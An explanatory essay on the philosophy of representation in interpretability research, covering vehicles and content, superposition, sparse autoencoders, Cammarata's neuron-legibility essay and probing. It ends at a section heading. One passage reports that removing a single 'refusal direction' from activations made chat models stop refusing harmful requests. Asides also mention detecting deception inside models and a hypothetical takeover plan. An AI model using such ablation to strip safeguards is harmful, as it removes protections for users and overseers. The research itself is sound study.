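# Philosophy of representation and the interpretation of AI systems

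## What it means to say that a neural network represents something

In the philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state whose job is to stand for something so that the system can act on it. Neuroscientists explain how a rat finds its way through a maze partly by saying that cells in its hippocampus represent places. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by the parts and causes inside it, use the same vocabulary when they report that a language model represents the position of the pieces on a board or the truth of a sentence. Philosophers were arguing about what makes such reports true of brains and early neural networks decades before language models existed.

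Claims that a neural network represents something have the form "state R inside the system represents property Z". Suppose a researcher claims that a pattern of activity halfway through a language model represents that the text is in French. She needs to specify exactly which pattern she means, since the model computes a vast number of values for every text, and to give evidence for the claim. Even with good evidence, she has to explain why the pattern represents French rather than accented letters or the word "de", which are also common in French text. The claim should also have consequences for the model's behaviour. If later parts of the model use the pattern to determine which language to write in, then switching it on during an English text should push the output towards French.

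### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for such models, a running total called the residual stream links the layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes components as reading from this stream and adding their results to it. Attention components move information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect a "river" three words earlier. The other components, multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, work on each position separately. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every text. The lists of numbers that the layers compute, called activations,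 change with the input, and researchers mostly look for R among them.

An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Much interpretability work assumes that a network encodes properties along directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), each pattern *i* that a layer encodes has a fixed vector φᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x), which measures how far the pattern is present in input *x*. The activation is then roughly a sum:

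a(x) ≈ f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

A two-dimensional example shows how to read such a direction. Suppose the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8). If a French text produces the activation (3, 4), multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. An English text that produces (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Many researchers think that real layers store more patterns than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly (this is called superposition), so a reading along one direction includes traces of other patterns.

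### Standing in for something, and getting it wrong

Organisms can do a lot without representations. A reflex ties a response directly to a stimulus, and a feedback loop can keep an animal on course moment by moment. An animal uses representations when it has to gather information about something, form an internal proxy for it and work on the proxy before acting. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) develops this picture into four conditions. Yetman holds that they are jointly sufficient for state R of system S to represent Z, but leaves open whether they are also necessary.

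1. R carries information about Z.
2. S can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly with regard to Z.
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R), where H is entropy, the average surprise at learning the value of a variable. If half of all texts are French, Z has an entropy of one bit. If the researcher's pattern is on for 90 per cent of French texts and 10 per cent of the rest, then knowing whether it is on leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits. Any value above zero satisfies the condition. The measure is also symmetrical, so the language of the text carries as much information about the pattern as the pattern does about the language, although no one would say that the language represents the pattern.

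The other conditions narrow what counts as a representation, which Yetman illustrates with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting the information it carries about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because the ink makes no difference to anyone's navigation. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in the circumstances. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. Crediting the squirrel with a goal and some grasp of the layout gives a single explanation for every attempt, whereas an account in terms of nerves and muscles would need a new explanation each time. Shea ties representation to successful behaviour. Yetman thinks this is too strong, because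 a walker who lines up the map's north with true south will get lost every time, even though the map still represents the streets.

A walker can misread an accurate map, but philosophers usually want to allow that a representation can itself be wrong. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit how things are, and information alone cannot account for this. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone's and carry just as much information. Their second case is a brain area that responds to faces and also to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by information alone, the area represents "face or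 outlet" and never makes a mistake. Its response to an outlet counts as an error only relative to a task, such as finding other people.

The same puzzle, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, arises for artificial networks. Changing a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier label it a gibbon. Does the classifier's state represent gibbons, or "gibbons and doctored pandas"? Poldrack (2020) answers in *The physics of representation* that engineers know they trained the network to minimise its errors in classifying objects, and by that standard the label is plainly wrong. This answer is persuasive for a classifier trained on human-made labels. It is harder to apply to a language model trained largely to predict the next token, because no label in that task marks a text as French. The standard for judging whether such a model's states misrepresent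 something depends on a theory of content, which is an account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

### Vehicle and content

In the claim that R represents Z, philosophers distinguish the vehicle from the content. The vehicle, R, is the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content, Z, is the object, property or fact that R represents. The vehicle need not resemble the content. An activation that represents French, for example, is a list of numbers.

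Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. Iwan Williams, in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, finds this confusion in two of the field's best-known papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features belong to the dog. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used "feature" for something in the image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes used it for a direction in activation space.

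Later papers still use "feature" in different ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* defines a feature as a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, from the following month, defines features as directions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things inside the model that the word can refer to, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) probably has the most useful definition: a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. On this definition, the feature is the vehicle of representation and "content" is what it represents. The same review cautions that a structure found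 this way may be only one of several that the model has for the concept.

The distinction between contents and vehicles separates two research questions. One is about contents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, such as whether the model does so with single neurons or with directions, and in which layer. A researcher can get one right and the other wrong, for example by finding exactly the direction that matters but mistaking a detector of accented letters for a detector of French.

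### The looser sense, and Ramsey's objection

Machine learning researchers commonly call any intermediate activation a representation of the input, whether or not the network goes on to use it. Baker and colleagues call this loose usage the first of three levels of thinking about representation. At this level, a state represents anything it carries information about. At the second level, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could read. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the information needed to identify an object, but not in a format from which a simple readout can extract it. At the third level, the system must actually use the state. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off activations, can show at most that information is present in a usable form. To show that the network uses it, researchers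 need interventions, in which they change an activation while the network is running.

Baker and colleagues do not regard the loose sense as a mistake. It lets engineers ask whether a layer keeps the information a task needs and discards the rest, without first settling whether the layer "really" represents anything. But it is so permissive that heart rate represents excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as the reverse.

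The philosopher William Ramsey has questioned since the 1990s whether the nodes in a neural network function as representations. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, during the rise of connectionism, the research on neural networks from which deep learning descends, he kept asking how they could, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) sets what he calls the job-description challenge, which is to explain how a physical state actually serves as a representation in the system that contains it. A theory of content does not meet this challenge, because it explains what a state is about on the assumption that the state is a representation. Ramsey thinks the symbols in classical computer models of the mind meet it, because they are elements of a model or simulation that the system uses to solve its problem.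 He thinks a unit that responds to a stimulus and sets off the next unit does not, because it is a relay whose role can be fully explained without mentioning information or content. He also rejects the idea that a network's weights as a whole "tacitly" encode its know-how, which in his view confuses representing something with being disposed to behave in a certain way.

In 2017 Ramsey wrote that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he called vacuous. Yetman quotes this and agrees that it applies to machine learning. The four conditions are meant to make the notion of representation substantive again.

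These four conditions probably don't go far enough to satisfy Ramsey. Poldrack mentions the beta cells of the pancreas, which respond reliably to blood sugar. He thinks few philosophers would say that these cells represent blood sugar in the way brains represent the contents of thought. But the cells appear to meet all four conditions: they carry information about blood sugar, the body releases insulin depending on their response, the regulation is robust, and the cells are part of the mechanism. So either the pancreas represents blood sugar or representation requires something more than these conditions.

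Poldrack, who holds that image-recognition networks do meet the challenge, suggests two features that might set them apart from beta cells. One is decoupling, which means that a representation can do its work when its object is absent. For example, experimenters have stimulated neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and made the animal behave as if it saw something that was not there. But decoupling does not exclude beta cells, because some diabetes drugs make them release insulin even when blood sugar is low. The other feature is structure. The layers of an image network build complex shapes out of simple ones, much as the visible world is built, and a beta cell has nothing comparable. This is closer to what Ramsey himself accepts, though he would still ask whether the network uses the match. *Representation Re-construed* keeps receptors as representations, but only in systems that scientists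 construe as organisms. That deals with the absurd cases, but it would make the status of a language model depend on whether anyone construes it as an organism.

### Three levels of explanation

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires analysing it at three levels. *Marr's Levels of Analysis* condenses his example of a cash register. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why. The register adds prices, and addition suits the purpose because, for example, the order of the goods does not affect the total. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the symbols it works on. To add 27 and 45, the register adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 2, 4 and 1 to get 7, giving 72. The level of physical realisation concerns the wires and transistors. A different register might solve the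 same problem with another algorithm, such as looking up every total in an enormous table.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the three levels to language models: the function that shaped the model, the solutions it seems to find, and the realisation of those solutions in weights and units. Claims about representation belong mainly to the middle level, that of the algorithm. For example, a researcher who locates a direction in a layer is describing the realisation, but makes a claim about the algorithm by adding that later layers use the direction as a sign of French.

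A network's good performance does not show which algorithm it uses. A model that continues French text in French might have a state that stands for French, or it might be matching stretches of text from its training data. Yetman thinks the basic issue about language models is whether they use representations or a kind of table look-up. Poldrack argues that pure look-up is unworkable for any hard task. A grey photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows 256 to the power of 1,542,984 different images, far too many to store. The argument shows that a capable network must have learned some structure that generalises, but not that any particular state inside it is a representation. Researchers still have to find and test candidate states to establish that.

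### Whether interpretability needs philosophy

In their position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that philosophers should be continuing partners in interpretability research. Their case rests on three open problems: how to divide a network into parts, what its features are, and how to detect deception from the inside. They question whether there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these is the real mechanism, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on whether one wants to control its outputs or detect deceit. On features, they draw on the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content, and on the long debate over theories of content. On deception, they point out that standard definitions require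 a liar to have beliefs and a deceiver to have intentions, so anyone who claims to have found lying inside a model needs an account of both.

Williams and colleagues answer six objections. The most serious is that the philosophical questions matter, but interpretability researchers can answer them without philosophers because they know their models best. They reply that scientists can and do contribute, but that doing philosophy well takes training and knowledge of the literature, without which researchers risk reinventing what philosophers worked out long ago. Philosophers are also often better placed to question how a problem has been framed, because they aren't doing the engineering.

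Their evidence for this reply is mixed. They cite work on causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a simple algorithm describes a network's inner causes. This work draws on philosophical writing about causation, but there the researchers benefited by reading philosophy, which is close to what the objector said they could do. Research on introspection supports the reply better. Early studies checked only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model could be accurate just because it has a lot of outside information about systems like itself. His proposals led to a joint study with interpretability researchers that set a stricter test, under which a model has privileged access to its own states only if it predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs.

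## Finding which part of the network carries a representation

A claim that state R represents Z has to specify which state R is. The simplest candidate is a single neuron. Researchers have also proposed directions through activation space, curved surfaces within it, and whole patterns of activity across a layer. The choice affects what they can find, because someone who inspects neurons one at a time may miss a property that hundreds of them represent together.

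### Single neurons

The neurons of a transformer are in its MLP layers. An MLP layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, then applies a simple function to each number in that list. In the simplest design, the function changes negative numbers to zero. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. The layer then multiplies the list by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

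An engineer could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves as before. She could not do this with neurons, because the function acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, clipping negative numbers to zero turns the pair (3, −2) into (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about (3.5, 0.7), which clipping leaves unchanged, so rotating back returns (3, −2).

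Reading neurons directly also has practical advantages. It requires no second trained model, as *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out. Researchers can remove a neuron to test what it does, and can repeat the same reading on another model of the same architecture.

The main objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

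### Whole patterns

Philosophers debating connectionism had already considered larger vehicles. Andy Clark's *Associative Engines* (1993) discusses NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its designers recorded the pattern of activity across its hidden units for each letter-sound pairing, then grouped similar patterns. The groups separated vowels from consonants. Networks that started from different random weights ended up with different weights but much the same groups, which suggests that the groups are a better guide to what the network learned than any single unit or weight.

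Nicholas Shea made the proposal precise in *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007). He argued that in some networks the vehicles of content are clusters in the space of hidden-layer activations, because these clusters explain how the network classifies new samples correctly. It does so because a new sample's activation falls in the same cluster as those of the samples it was trained on. Feraz Azhar (2016) instead proposed polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and used mutual information to define their content. He also offered this account as a solution to the disjunction problem.

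Clusters suit a network that sorts each input into one of a few classes, but they suit a language model less well, because a single activation may have to represent that a text is French, legal and polite, among other things. If each combination of 20 independent yes-or-no properties needed its own region, the layer would need over a million regions, and the model would have to learn each one separately. If each property instead had its own vehicle that could combine with the others, the model would need only 20 vehicles.

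### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis provides such a vehicle. Under this hypothesis, each property has its own direction, and the network combines properties by adding their directions. A neuron is then a special case, a direction that runs along a single axis. The hypothesis is plausible partly because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read off a direction in one step.

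There is good evidence for a weak form of the hypothesis, on which networks encode some properties along directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Arditi and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models and found that each had a single direction involved in refusing requests. When they removed it from the activations, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. This doesn't show that networks encode every property this way.

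A layer with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, so if it holds more than *d* features, in superposition, some of their directions must overlap. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. Later layers read each feature the same way they read the direction for French. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a feature at strength 1 adds −0.5 to the reading for each of the other two.

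If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Clipping at zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which removes the interference. If the first two are active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third reads −1, which clipping turns into 0. The readings still identify the two active features, but at half their strength. If all three are active at strength 1, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero, the same as when none are active.

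Superposition therefore depends on features being rarely active. If each of the three is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 1 per cent of the inputs that activate any of them. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have many more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in this example.

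The hypothesis also explains polysemantic neurons. If a layer's features lie along directions that do not match its axes, each neuron will respond to several of them. But superposition could occur in one part of a model and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

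### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are in superposition, researchers have to work out the features' directions from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

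Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and store the activations of one layer. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For each stored activation *a*, the autoencoder computes a list *f* with a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

W₁ is a matrix of weights, b₁ is a list of constants, and ReLU is the function that clips negative numbers to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

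â = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants, little by little, to reduce the loss:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers keep the columns of W₂ at length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

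The activation (3, 4) shows why the penalty favours sparse descriptions. A dictionary with a feature along (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it using that feature alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. A dictionary with features along the two axes needs strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the first has a lower loss, so training moves towards it. The penalty also introduces a small error. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 5 gives a loss of 2, whereas a strength of 4.8 gives a reconstruction error of 0.04 and a penalty of 1.92, for a loss of 1.96. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct the feature at less than its true strength.

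The same arithmetic helps explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose the model encodes "French" and "legal" along directions at right angles, and a French contract activates both at strength 1. Describing the contract with two features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "French legal text" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has spare capacity, training will tend to add the combined feature, even if the model has no separate vehicle for French legal text.

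Bricken and colleagues saw splitting in their one-layer model. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for digits in base64 strings, one for letters in them, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The loss does not determine whether the model has one vehicle here or three.

### Curved surfaces

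Some properties don't fit along a line. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. This places Sunday next to Monday, rather than at the opposite end of a line, and makes moving forward two days the same rotation from any starting day. Intervening on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

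In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a more elaborate case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model text with a fixed line width and studied how it predicts where each line will break. The model represents the number of characters since the last break as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention components twist this curve relative to a second curve for the line width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left. A sparse autoencoder splits the curve into a family of features, each active over a range of character counts. These features are real enough to be useful, but someone examining them one by one could easily miss that they form an ordered sequence and that the model works on the sequence as a whole.

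These findings count against the idea that every vehicle is a single direction. The circle lies in a plane that two directions span, but neither direction represents a particular day, and distance along either one doesn't measure "how much Tuesday" there is. Because two directions still span the plane, the findings don't refute the idea that networks add directions together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* now counts low-dimensional manifolds, which are curves and surfaces with few dimensions, alongside directions as ways models encode concepts, and cites 2026 work by Wurgaft and colleagues.

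### How well the dictionaries hold up

One test of a dictionary is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion to computing power relies on an extrapolation, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to do well, though he guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful. What the reconstruction leaves out clearly affects the model's predictions, so a researcher cannot conclude that a model lacks a representation just because the dictionary lacks a feature for it.

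Dictionaries also differ from one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only about 30 per cent of them. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned, and could often break these down further. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can yield dictionaries that score well on common measures of interpretability. An intelligible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of what the model learned.

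Other results suggest that some learned features duplicate neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many of their features closely track a single neuron. For these features, the neuron's activation predicts which tokens the feature fires on, with a median AUC of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is chance. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and use them to trace the causes of a model's outputs. This result weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features, because one of the main reasons for doing so was that the features would give sparser descriptions.

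### Cammarata's return to neurons

While at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata helped establish that neurons are polysemantic, first through research on InceptionV1 and later by starting the project that explained so few of GPT-2 XL's neurons. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he argues that the field had misread the evidence. His working hypothesis is that the network's own neurons and circuits are its "legible building blocks".

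His most striking example is the neuron for cats and cars. According to Hindustan Times, it fires for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now reads it as detecting pointed things. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. A description is more credible if it correctly predicts which new images will activate the neuron, and this one seems to. The new description doesn't make the older one false. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

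Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training through small, related steps. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination arbitrary. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to flaws in the network's design. After he improved the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

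The evidence for language models is less direct. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, judged about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7 per cent he could interpret in 2023. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he tentatively estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both can have a separate job for each.

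The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures use different criteria, so the increase does not measure progress on a single scale. In 2023, a short explanation had to account for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation, whereas the new figure is based on a judgement that one meaning predominates. A neuron could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. The comparison with Qwen3-32B changes the model as well as the criterion, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise to 90 per cent is not like for like. Cammarata himself says that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing".

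Nanda thinks the essay's criterion for a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that a clear label for every neuron would be enough, because understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The content that matters for safety could then belong to the combination, as with the whole patterns that Clark and Shea discussed.

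Older results on InceptionV1 also count against the strongest form of Cammarata's claim. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features with more uniform meanings. Cammarata could reply that these features are offshoots of a single generalisation, but the split is still useful to a researcher who wants to know which offshoot is active.

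A related question is how many neurons a model uses at once. In November 2026 Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors released a companion paper that tested this on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, this model selects parts of each layer to use, which together contain 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the 320 most active of these and setting the rest to zero raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so explaining a prediction by the largest model means accounting for many more neurons.

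### Whether there is one true decomposition

Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints. Many interpretability researchers hoped that a good enough method would similarly divide a network into the units that the network itself computes with. For several years the most influential version of this hope was the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a network does can be broken down into operations on directions, each with a specific function and a single meaning that people can understand. If the hypothesis is true, a sparse autoencoder is an imperfect tool for recovering a list of features that exists independently of the method.

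The hypothesis combines a claim about format with a claim about meaning, and either could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions that no one can interpret, or it might have states with clear contents that are not single directions, such as a circular representation of the days of the week.

Critics of the hypothesis argue that if there were one correct list of features, dictionaries should converge on it as they grow, yet their features keep splitting and differ from one training run to the next. Defenders can reply that a better training method might converge, but so far that is only a hope. Critics also argue that the hypothesis may explain understanding only by assuming it. If a model understands the concept of a dog by activating a dog feature, one can ask how the feature understands it, and so on without end. The reply is that the feature doesn't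 need to understand anything if the rest of the network uses it in the right way. That seems correct, but it means that a feature's meaning depends on its use, so a list of labelled directions cannot be the whole explanation.

The third argument comes from Daniel Dennett, who heard the designer of one chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This was a true and useful description of its play, but no part of the program explicitly encoded that goal. The early queen moves resulted from many other rules working together. A language model could have goals or knowledge that are tacit in the same way, and even a complete dictionary would contain no feature for them. Ramsey would say that the program was merely disposed to play this way and did not represent the goal. On his view, the example doesn't reveal a missing vehicle, but it still shows that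 a full inventory of representations could leave out something important about behaviour.

Cammarata's essay revives the hope of finding natural divisions in the network, but places them at neurons instead of learned directions. An MLP layer treats each neuron separately, which gives this view some support. The view is less helpful for the residual stream, where no axis is special and Linsefors still expects something like superposition. So even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers will probably need other units to describe what passes between layers.

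Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues hold that the right cut depends on the purpose. The cases above fit this view. An engineer who wants to stop a model refusing requests needs only a single direction, but a researcher who wants to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters needs the curve. Whatever the purpose, a cut still has to predict what happens when someone changes the states it picks out, and the dictionaries from random networks show how easily an arbitrary cut can look meaningful. Pluralism is awkward for safety work, because if the inventory of a model's features depends on the method and its settings, then "we found no feature for deception" applies only to one dictionary of one layer. A different cut of the same model might reveal such a feature.

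## Testing whether a state carries information and the model uses it

A researcher who has identified a neuron, direction or curve still has to show that it represents something. Probes and interventions can both mislead, so it matters what a claim about representation requires.

### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests that researchers can run on language models. She divides a model at one layer. The layers up to that point turn the input into an activation, and the later layers turn the activation into an output. Her candidate vehicle is the layer's whole pattern of activations across the inputs of a task. A single activation won't do, because a value that never varies carries no mutual information about anything. The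 pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the pattern carries information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

Yetman's four conditions overlap heavily with these. The information condition is nearly the same, and the other three, on exploitability, robust behaviour and causal role, spell out what Harding calls use. Yetman and Harding disagree about whether representation is relative to a task and whether a representation must be capable of error. Yetman uses the map of Toronto to argue both points.

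Suppose someone uses a map of Toronto to walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. On Harding's criteria, the map represents the streets relative to that journey. Yetman objects that having the map should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. This is a good objection to defining the task narrowly, but Harding could define it as finding one's way around Toronto, and her account would then give the same result as Yetman's. Specifying a task is also practical, since every experiment uses a particular set of inputs and some measure of good output. It also helps guard against generalizing from one task to another, because a state that a model uses to complete short factual sentences may do nothing when the model drafts a contract.

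The disagreement about error is harder to settle. Harding wants representations to help explain a system's failures, so she proposes testing for misrepresentation by correcting the state and checking whether the output improves. Suppose BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb, so she changes the activation to mark the word as a noun. If she is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

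Yetman replies with the example of a map that shows Toronto's highways correctly but gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, so its errors don't explain any failure. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and leaves it out of the conditions.

The example counts against Harding's test more than against her criterion. The side streets on the map are still wrong, and the criterion requires only that error be possible. But correcting them wouldn't improve the driver's journey, so the test would miss the error. In a later version of *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding accepts that misrepresentation usually but not always makes performance worse. An improvement after a correction is therefore good evidence that the state was wrong, but a lack of improvement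 is little evidence that it was right.

### How a probe works

To find out whether a layer carries information about French, a researcher collects a few thousand texts and labels each one as French or not. She runs the language model on them and stores the layer's activation for each text. She sets some of the texts aside and trains a small classifier on the rest to predict the label from the activation, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. She then tests the classifier on the texts she set aside to see whether the pattern it learned generalises.

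A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. It turns the total, *s*, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the weights are the earlier direction for French, (0.6, 0.8), and the constant is −2.5, the French text's activation, (3, 4), gives a total of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and a probability of 0.92 that the text is French. The English text's activation, (4, −3), gives −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer between the activation and the answer, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

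The probe's loss puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the property:

I(Z, activation) ≥ H(Z) − loss

A probe that is right about French 90 per cent of the time, and always assigns 90 per cent probability to its answer, has an average loss of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. This guarantees that the activations carry at least the 0.53 bits of the earlier example. A probe that is right just as often but always assigns 99 per cent has a loss of about 0.68 bits, which guarantees only 0.32 bits. The second guarantee is lower only because the probe is worse at reading the same activations.

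A failed probe is poor evidence that information is missing. Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult probably can too, but a child's failure is weak evidence that an adult would fail. Researchers prefer small probes because, if a small probe can extract the information, the much larger network that follows the layer probably could too.

### Why a good probe proves little

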